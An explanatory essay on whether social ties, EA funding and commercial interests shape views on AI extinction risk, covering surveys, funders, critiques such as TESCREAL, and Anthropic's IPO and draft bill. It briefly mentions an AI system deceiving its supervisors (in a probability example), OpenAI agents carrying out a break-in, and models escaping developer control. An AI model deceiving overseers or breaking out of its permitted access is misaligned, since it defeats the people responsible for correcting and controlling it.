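# Community ties, funding and the disagreement over AI risk

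## The groups in the dispute and four ways a group can shape belief

Researchers, forecasters and campaigners disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In 2023, eleven people who were worried about this risk and eleven who were sceptical spent eight weeks reading about and debating the question. At the end, the worried group gave a median 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

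A gap that size might come from honest differences over what counts as evidence, and it might also come from social and professional ties. People tend to believe what their friends, employers and funders believe, and most people who study AI risk for a living have an employer or a funder with a view on it. Each side accuses the other of being influenced in this way. Sceptics point to a close-knit movement with wealthy donors, while people worried about AI risk point to academic pride and to companies with products to sell. Judging either accusation requires some knowledge of who these people are and how belonging to a group could change what they say about AI.

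### The groups

Many of the arguments for AI catastrophe first took shape in the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its readers are pessimistic by most standards. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 65% chance that humanity will reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people, which leaves 35% for disasters of every kind, including AI. Donations fund the forum, but most readers earn their living elsewhere. In the same survey, 36% of respondents worked for a business, 26% were students, and about 16% worked or studied in AI.

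Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The Fortune article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, a pledge to donate at least a tenth of one's income. In the 2022 *EA Survey*, global poverty was still one of members' two highest-rated causes, along with AI risk. The more involved members were, the more they favoured causes that concern the long-run future, including AI risk.

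Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement tend to be young and left-leaning. Forlini reports that in 2024, 70% were left-leaning, 68.8% were male, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. These figures come from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024*, a voluntary survey with 2,078 respondents. Less committed members probably answered less often, so the figures describe committed members better than the rest. The main source of EA grants is Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. EA overlaps heavily with the rationalists. In 2023, 28% of LessWrong readers called themselves effective altruists and another 35% said "sorta".

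Much of the AI safety field comes from these two movements, and it has become something like a community of its own. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper, describes researchers who share a commitment to long-term and catastrophic risk, a set of methods, and overlapping networks of funders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit network that has its own jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation, and they saw a risk of intellectual monoculture.

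AI ethics is the study of harms that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the field to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. A workshop series on fairness in machine learning began in 2014, and a dedicated conference followed in 2018. Scholars in the field generally think the chance of an AI escaping human control is negligible for the foreseeable future. Universities employ many of them, charitable foundations support others, and some have worked on ethics teams at technology companies. They often complain that money and attention go to speculative dangers instead of present harms, though safety researchers sometimes dispute that this imbalance exists.

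Their view of the safety community can be harsh. *Whose Safety?* ties it to eugenics and "utopian-apocalyptic fantasies", and draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies that includes rationalism and EA. Bristow and colleagues warn that the picture of two hostile camps is a caricature. They point out that both sides support many of the same rules and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. They also describe a difference in priorities. Ethics scholars tend to put first the people who already carry the heaviest burdens, while safety researchers tend to put first the greatest number of people, including future generations. Because this difference doesn't depend on forecasts, the two groups could agree on every probability and still disagree over budgets.

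Academic machine-learning researchers are a far larger and older group, with roots in the 1950s, and most belong to neither camp. Universities, government grants and, increasingly, industry fund their work. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the median answer was about a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for newer surveys with similar results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe). In that survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the answers fell into two clusters, one that treats AI as a tool people can control and one that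 treats it as an agent they may not be able to control. EA money also funds some academic research. By June 2022, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's page *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

The staff of AI companies are the newest sizeable group. DeepMind dates from 2010, OpenAI from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. They earn salaries and often shares. They expect fast progress. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the Anthropic staff they surveyed expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A person can hold this belief about capability whether they think the result will be wonderful or deadly. Many EA adherents have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and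 Google DeepMind because, as Forlini reports, they believe either result is possible. The companies' staff also disagree with one another. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki favoured binding rules to slow the race towards AI that builds its own successors, and that some employees were breaking ranks over catastrophic risk as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

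Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first of them during a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They tend to be sceptical about AI risk, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found them less pessimistic than specialists. Those who earn money from forecasting get it from contracts and research studies, and few have a career that depends on whether AI is dangerous. Even so, their funding overlaps with that of other groups in the dispute, since Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project in which the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, estimated the risk at 0.12%.

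### From group to stated belief

At least four different processes can lead a group's members to agree, so it is hard to infer the cause from the agreement alone. A critic who says that somebody "only believes that because of the people around them" could mean any of the four.

In selection, people join a group, or the group hires or funds them, because they already hold its view. Members of a sailing club, for example, already thought sailing was worth the money when they joined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) shows that many writers define AI safety as a field that deals mainly or only with catastrophic harm, so a person who expects no catastrophe has little reason to enter it. The worried participants of 2023 were also a selected group, since the organisers found them through referrals from Open Philanthropy staff and the wider EA community.

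Peer influence changes people's minds both by giving them information and by pressuring them to conform. Suppose a new employee hears from everyone in the office that a certain supplier is unreliable. She may come to agree because her colleagues have seen late deliveries that she hasn't, or because disagreeing would be socially awkward. Staff at AI companies clearly get some information from their colleagues. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the large laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. A belief that spreads through their offices may therefore rest on something outsiders cannot check. The two kinds of influence look much the same from outside. The EA survey's link between deep involvement and long-term priorities is similarly ambiguous, because involvement may persuade people or the unpersuaded may drift away.

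Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way shaped by what one wants to be true, usually without noticing. A buyer who loves a house reads about a damp patch in the surveyor's report and decides it is probably nothing, but if she had disliked the house, she would have rejected it because of the same patch. The motive may be money, comfort or a good opinion of one's own life's work. Psychologists call it identity-protective cognition when the aim is to keep one's standing in a group that holds a certain view. A safety researcher whose friends all expect disaster has this kind of motive to doubt a reassuring result, as does an academic whose colleagues laugh at talk of extinction when the result is alarming.

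Critics often conflate conflict of interest with motivated reasoning. A person has a conflict of interest when they have a stake, such as a salary, equity or a grant, that one answer to a question would help or harm. The stake is a fact about the person's situation, so it is a reason to look for biased judgement but doesn't prove it, since an engineer with valuable shares may still have weighed the evidence carefully.

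The fourth route is insincerity, where people misrepresent or hide their beliefs in public. Axios reports that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development, critics see either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". A person who is privately afraid may also keep quiet for the sake of investors or a reputation for good sense. In both cases, people may still judge the evidence soundly, but the public record of who believes what becomes less accurate.

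### Which routes make a belief less likely to be true

Motivated reasoning and pressure to conform damage a belief because they push a person towards a conclusion for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Information from peers normally improves a belief. Selection does not change how well each member reasons, and it misleads only people who judge a claim by how many members believe it. For example, a hundred safety researchers who think AI is dangerous are weak evidence of danger if people who thought otherwise never applied.

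Two terms from probability theory make the differences easier to see. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To combine them, turn the prior into odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, that does not prove that any of them is biased. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, which is odds of 1 to 4, and Ben thinks there is a 1% chance, or 1 to 99. Both read about an experiment in which an AI system deceived its supervisors, and both judge this result three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Ana's odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, and Ben's become 3 to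 99, or about 3%. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 40.

Bias would affect a different part of the calculation. If Ana had wanted to keep believing that AI is safe enough, she might have found a reason to dismiss the experiment as meaningless, given it a likelihood ratio of 1, and stayed at 20%. Peer influence can push her too far the other way. Suppose a friend tells her that he has become more worried too, and she counts his worry as new evidence of the same strength, although he has only read the same report. She then multiplies her odds by three twice, which gives 9 to 4, or 69%. Close communities are prone to this error even when everyone in them is honest, because members hear the same few arguments from many people.

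Testimony also has a likelihood ratio. If a waiter would recommend the fish whether or not it was good, his advice has a ratio of about 1, and the diner should keep the opinion she already had. Learning to ignore the waiter gives her no reason to think the fish is bad.

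## The case that community and grants sustain belief in AI catastrophe

In the strongest version of their case, critics of the rationalist and EA communities argue that these communities find people who are already inclined to worry about AI, surround them with worried friends and colleagues, pay their salaries, and make it hard for them to change their minds. The group's estimates of risk would then stay higher than the evidence warrants, even if every member were sincere and fairly careful.

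Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy make a version of this case in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that several overlapping movements have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, forums and career advisers bring in people who write forecasts and papers, which then give others a reason to join.

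### Recruitment and the supply of arguments

Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to talk about the ethics of her subject. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how advanced AI could destroy humanity. Through the group she finds online forums, which lead her to a career in reducing AI risk. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Even if nobody pressures her to accept these ideas, she may go for years without meeting anyone well prepared to argue against them.

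Training programmes and fellowships draw people further into the field. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study, complained to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that non-profits tied to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and described a funnel that draws scientists and policy staff into one ideology. People inside the field joke about the incentive to recruit. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer who brings in two others believes she has doubled her impact,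 and points out that if everybody reasoned this way, nobody would do any research.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had helped at a rationalist summer camp for teenagers, explained his doubts about high estimates of AI risk in a 2023 essay. He thought that the camp, and the adult workshops run by its parent organisation at the time, made people pliable by taking them out of their normal lives for long stretches. He argued that such isolation makes people more receptive to many kinds of unusual belief, whether or not the belief is true. An instructor told him that the camp had separated from its parent organisation after 2019 and had tried to fix these problems. Sempere also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI, and he attributed some of this to social pressure.

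Sempere's more general argument, which doesn't depend on pressure, is that a small, clever community has spent years producing arguments that AI will be catastrophic, while no comparable group has spent years looking for counterarguments. People who hear the case and find it silly move on. The objections therefore come from people who have spent little time on the question, and full-time believers can answer them one at a time.

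A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are ten independent reasons to worry about catastrophe and ten to be reassured, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who knew all twenty would keep her original estimate, because they cancel. But suppose believers have found nine of the reasons for worry, while part-time sceptics have found only two of the reasons for reassurance. Someone who read everything in print and judged every argument correctly would see seven more reasons for worry than for reassurance, so her odds of catastrophe would rise by a factor of 1.5⁷, or about 17. If she started at 1%, she would finish at about 15%. To correct for this, she would have to guess how many good objections nobody has yet taken the time to find.

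This argument also applies to true beliefs, which weakens it. A forecaster quoted by Sempere recalls that defenders of evolution had also built up large stores of rebuttals to creationists, and they were right. People who understand a subject often agree about it. The forecaster thought it more informative to look at who leaves. If neuroscientists and machine-learning engineers who know the relevant science hear the case for AI catastrophe and leave unconvinced, their absence from the field should worry those who remain. Sempere took the selection of arguments as a reason to lower his estimate but not to abandon it. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%.

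The growth in recruitment is also hard to interpret. Applications to MATS rose during years when AI systems improved enormously, which alone would have drawn more students, and Transformer reports that safety has become popular in ordinary computer science departments too. Some people also join for the company but remain unconvinced. Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Her study describes how the community passes on its beliefs, but it does not measure how much anyone's estimate of risk changed after joining.

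### A few funders

Most recruits need a salary, and few institutions will pay one. US federal agencies have shown little interest in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Researchers who do not want to work for an AI company therefore depend on donors, many of whom have close ties to EA. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. A small circle of like-minded donors supports MATS and similar programmes.

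An organisation can depend heavily on one donor. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that the next wave of money awaits the stock-market listings of AI companies. The research group Epoch AI lists more than $34 million from Coefficient since March 2025 on its donor page, *Funders*. New funds don't always bring new donors. The initial money for Lightcone Commons, a grant programme announced in 2026, comes partly from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has supported the field for years, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

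Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has tried to total this funding. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier tally in which she counted more than $1 billion and traced much of it to a handful of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. Her October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion, of which she attributes about 71%, or roughly $2 billion, to Coefficient Giving.

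The total is given to four digits but is less precise than that, because the map combines grants that donors have already paid with projections of what they will pay. Projected grants have not yet funded anyone's work, so they can't explain what researchers believe today. They could influence people who hope to receive them, but that is a weaker claim. Including projections also affects the 71%. If most of the projected money comes from one donor, that donor's share of the money already paid could be quite different. The difference between the earlier and later tallies also can't be read as a year's growth.

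Other counts vary so much that they must be using different definitions. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put the same network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s presentation of these figures deceptive. According to the Bull Moose Project's own report, $611 million went to political candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

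Even Weiss-Blatt's full total of $2.879 billion is small beside what companies spend on building AI, which Axios put at hundreds of billions of dollars in *Behind the Curtain*. It is 1.4% of $200 billion, the lowest amount that phrase allows. Transformer estimates that the computing power for a single leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions, so one training run could cost as much as Coefficient gave in the whole period Transformer counted. This comparison makes it hard to believe that safety donors are drowning out everyone else who talks about AI, but it does less to answer the charge about safety researchers themselves. If one foundation pays for much of the work in a field of a few thousand people, it can matter a great deal to them, even if its budget is small compared with what companies spend.

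Funding may also encourage particular forecasts. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that people who say human-level AI is close attract funding and attention, and that the safety community made such claims hard to check. Some researchers kept their reasons private on the grounds that a good explanation of why AI was close might help somebody build it, so outsiders had to take the conclusion on trust. Taylor was criticising claims about when advanced AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be, but a community that expects to have less time to prepare will usually expect a worse result.

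Readers objected that anyone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in the other direction. AI professors who remembered earlier collapses in funding had good reason to play down their field's prospects, and many did. Taylor accepted that such pressure existed and said it should be included in the same calculation. Later events favoured the people she criticised. Six years later, a commenter who had sympathised with her wrote that those who talked up AI in 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

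The field's history is a better reply to the charge about money. Yudkowsky founded MIRI about 25 years ago, before EA existed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote off people who worked on extinction risks as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics viewed such people as suspiciously as they would a religious recruiter. A talented programmer who chose this work in 2008 was probably giving up both pay and reputation. Grants therefore can't explain the founders' beliefs, but they could help explain why later arrivals, who had a career to gain, came to the same view and kept it.

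Donors also pay for criticism. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published the long complaint about insularity that supplies much of this evidence. Under its old name, Coefficient also paid for the 2023 project that gave sceptical forecasters eight weeks to argue their side. Money also seems to affect what researchers study more than whether they think AI is dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and worries about extinction himself, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI system, "misguided". He blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

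Some recipients may not notice a funder's opinions. Before Bankman-Fried's fortune collapsed in 2022, his FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and Ahmed said they thought of it as just another grant. She wants researchers to disclose more about their funding, as they must when the tobacco industry pays them, and reports having seen forum posts that advised people to leave out a project's connection with EA. Her example suggests that readers may not know where the money came from, but also that a professor can accept it without adopting the funder's beliefs.

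### Friends, homes and senior figures

Transformer reports that safety researchers in the Bay Area and London often share houses and date one another, which is less common among professions than having funders. It also reports that it would be difficult to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at an AI company. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes the point as satire, asking readers to imagine that drone safety had been handed to young enthusiasts who live in the same group houses, go to the same parties as the drone companies' staff, and fear mainly that superintelligent dogs will learn to fly drones.

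A safety researcher who decides that the risk is tiny could find herself at odds with her employer, housemates and partner all at once, whereas changing her mind about a big question in an ordinary job wouldn't disrupt her home life. Living and working closely together also changes what seems normal. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic in September 2026 when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe, numbers that were unremarkable in the researchers' own circles. Sempere recalled meeting someone at an EA social event who was 96% sure that AI would bring doom by 2070, although this person had done badly on a test of whether their probabilities matched how often they were right.

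Intimacy of this kind is less unusual than it sounds. Academics marry each other often enough to have a name, the "two-body problem", for a couple's struggle to find jobs at the same university. A small field that worked almost alone for a decade was bound to become close, and people who trust each other share results faster. The friendships also cross one of the main divides in the dispute. If many researchers have friends at the companies building AI, some of the social pressure on them should be to worry less about AI. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handle the resulting tensions in good faith, though the article adds that such ties at the very least look like conflicts of interest.

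The clearest harms that insiders have described come from disagreeing with senior figures. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who once belonged to EA, warned in 2020 about what the movement calls "value-alignment". *How democratic is effective altruism really* recounts that she took this to mean agreement with EA's accepted values, methods and priorities, and even its diet. The following year she and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, wrote *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study threats to humanity's survival. They argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian" picture of the future that most people don't share, and that it needed a wider range of voices and more democratic control. In her 2023 essay *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer described the field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

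By Cremer's account, the pair lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in publishing the paper. They wrote 28 versions and had more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were expected to be sceptical. Some reviewers generously helped improve the arguments. Others said that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, then tried to stop publication. Senior scholars said privately that criticising central figures in EA could make it impossible to get money from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a hostile response was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA.

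She also wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, so the episode shows that scholars were afraid of funders but not that any funder punished them. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied online that he was sorry people had discouraged them and that he would be glad to pay for deep criticism of EA and of longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously. But a fear can silence people whether or not it is justified, and those who stay silent never find out whether it was. Other critics inside EA have pointed out that a chilling effect leaves few examples because the papers it prevents are never written, which also makes its size almost impossible to measure.

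Cremer and Kemp criticised the field's values and methods, not the claim that AI is dangerous. Sempere gives an example that directly concerns the risk estimates. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates the risk from AI by splitting the route to catastrophe into steps that must all happen, then multiplying their probabilities. Five steps at 80% each give only 33%, so the method tends to produce moderate answers. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the method is biased towards low estimates. Sempere thought that Soares might be partly right and that a careful person would give some weight to both possibilities. But he felt pressure in his circle to treat the matter as closed because Soares had dealt with it in a blog post.

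Members of the community still disagree about AI risk. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI system with the wrong goals taking control, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard positions than expected and thought outsiders underestimate how split the field is. This disagreement makes it unlikely that senior figures simply dictate what everyone thinks. It doesn't rule out selection, because even the lowest estimates of risk within the group could be well above most people's. The forecasters Sempere quotes noted that two researchers known as the community's sceptics still thought AI was "a very big deal".

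### A sense of importance

People who gain nothing in money or friendship from believing in AI catastrophe may still gain a purpose. If the next few years will decide whether humanity survives, the few people working on the problem have the most important job in the world, and anyone who comes to doubt the forecast loses that role too. One co-founder of the workshops that troubled Sempere later said that their talk of the end of the world had served partly to make the organisation feel important. This motive could also explain why some people believed early on, which money can't. It might affect research too. Transformer quotes scientists who warn that people who sincerely fear "rogue" AI may read too much into experiments that seem to show it, much as researchers in the 1970s did with the signs that apes made.

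The wish to feel needed may contribute to belief in AI catastrophe, but it is hard to judge how much. Doctors and firefighters also like to feel needed, and believing that one's children may not grow up is not purely comforting.

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru trace this sense of mission to older movements. Torres, a philosopher, spent ten years in the effective altruism movement, partly on AI safety, and now calls it "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Gebru is a computer scientist and a leading figure in AI ethics. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope to improve or surpass the human body, create superhuman intelligence and settle space. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute,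 DAIR, summarises their thesis that the drive to build human-level AI grew out of these ideas, and that the ideas have roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

On this account, hopes and fears about AI come from the same set of beliefs. Torres told Hendrix that the founders of companies such as DeepMind learned from these movements that a superintelligent machine would either bring utopia or, if its values were wrong, kill everyone by default. Torres said the profit motive explains at most half of the AI race. On this account, anyone who holds these beliefs has to treat AI as the pivotal event of history and can disagree only about the outcome. Parts of this history are well documented. *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (Crary, 2026) traces Bostrom's path from an email list of "Extropians" in his student days to the World Transhumanist Association, which he co-founded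 in 1998, and then to 2002, when he coined the term "existential risk".

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many arguments in Silicon Valley rest on shared assumptions that outsiders would find strange, but denies that the people who share them hold a single ideology. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres and Gebru similarly concede that many employees at the companies have never accepted the grand vision or don't know about it.

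Brennan's best example is a stronger objection to the thesis as an explanation of high estimates of risk. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone and wants research to stop. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Torres and Gebru place in the same bundle, thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. If both men belong to the same tradition, it may explain why each thinks AI matters so much, but something else has to explain why they expect opposite results. Brennan thinks that Torres, too, differs from longtermists mainly over facts, since anyone who believed that AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years would worry about it, with or without a philosophy of the far future.

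## The case that commercial interests shape what AI companies say about risk

AI companies have far more money at stake in the dispute than safety researchers do. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Critics of the industry agree that such sums distort what it says about risk, but disagree about the direction. Some think companies and their employees play down the danger to protect revenue, shares and their good opinion of themselves. Others think companies exaggerate it, because a frightening product sounds powerful and frightened politicians may pass laws that hurt competitors.

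A critic can explain anything a company says about risk by claiming that reassuring executives are protecting their product and alarmed ones are advertising it. These two theories can only be tested where they predict different behaviour.

### Reasons to play the danger down

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, examined the first theory in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s answered the evidence on cancer by insisting that the science was too unsettled to justify government action. Other industries later did the same over acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. They were addressing officials and the public, so persuading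 scientists mattered little. ExxonMobil's publicity cast doubt on the science of climate change while the company's own scientists confirmed it.

Baum expected this strategy to work even better for AI. Doctors outside the tobacco industry could study smoking, but those who know most about advanced AI are often building it. He compared this to leaving the study of lung cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Nobody can yet settle the question by experiment, because the dangerous systems do not exist. Some of the companies also run the platforms where people get their news.

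In 2018 Baum found only hints that commercial interests were shaping what AI companies said about risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had dismissed fears of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, but nobody was paying for advertising campaigns. He cited a survey of 45 projects to build human-level AI, in which only two dismissed the risks. He took no side on whether the sceptics were right, since a claim can be convenient for a company and still be true.

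The theory could be true even if everyone is honest. For example, an engineer might own $5 million of shares in the AI company she works for. If she concludes that her work endangers everybody, she must either give up a job she likes or stay and think less of herself, so she has a motive to find the reassuring arguments convincing. She also has a reason to get the answer right, because she would die in a catastrophe too, whereas a tobacco executive could choose not to smoke. But her opinion alone hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe, and it could easily end her career.

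### Reasons to play the danger up

Baum also saw that a company might express concern about AI to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluting companies advertise their environmental work. Other critics suspect that companies want regulation, as long as they can write it themselves. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues against leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. The worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

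A rule that imposes fixed costs could help the large companies it restrains, because those costs take a bigger share of a smaller competitor's revenue. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If a new law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on audits, the expense would be less than a thousandth of Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $40 million.

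Anthropic attracts more suspicion of commercial motives than its rivals because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, talks about danger so often. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes him asking the government once more to impose his own proposals on every leading AI company, and being received coldly outside Anthropic. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing to sell shares listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the things investors should know about. Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also builds AI, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

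Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. A company that leaves out a known risk invites lawsuits from shareholders, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include extinction whether or not the executives worry about it. The length of the risk section is even weaker evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put it at 69,800 words, but the quantum-computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400. The warnings didn't deter buyers, and Anthropic's shares sold at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested.

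### What each theory predicts

Under the two theories, companies would behave differently when the public isn't watching. The comparison should also include a third possibility, that the companies mean what they say about danger.

| | Lobbying | Safety spending | Private talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies play danger down | They oppose binding rules | Low, since a large budget would concede the danger | More worried than in public |
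| Companies play danger up | They seek rules that cost rivals more | Enough to attract publicity | Less worried than in public |
| Companies are sincerely worried | They accept rules that cost them money | High, even where it brings in no revenue | Much the same as in public |

Commercial influence is best documented in lobbying. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Amodei described the fight over it in a December 2026 post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). By his account, every large AI company detested the bill, far more than they normally detest legislation. He spent weeks writing amendments to soften their opposition, but they still found the result too strict. Anthropic then sent a letter of cautious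 support, and an investor made extreme threats to get it to oppose the bill outright. The governor vetoed the bill.

The episode fits the first theory well for most of the industry. It counts less against the second than it seems to, because SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have spared small developers, so companies hoping to use regulation against start-ups had no reason to support it.

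A company can talk about danger in general and still resist particular rules, as OpenAI has done. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. A month later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI law. The industry has since begun the kind of spending that Baum could not find in 2018. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

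Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is a modest sum for Anthropic, about a quarter of one per cent of its revenue for half a year, but a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have given nothing.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. This was a better test of the company because outsiders could compare its private requests with its public statements.

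*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft bill's terms. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and could take payment from the companies, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety.

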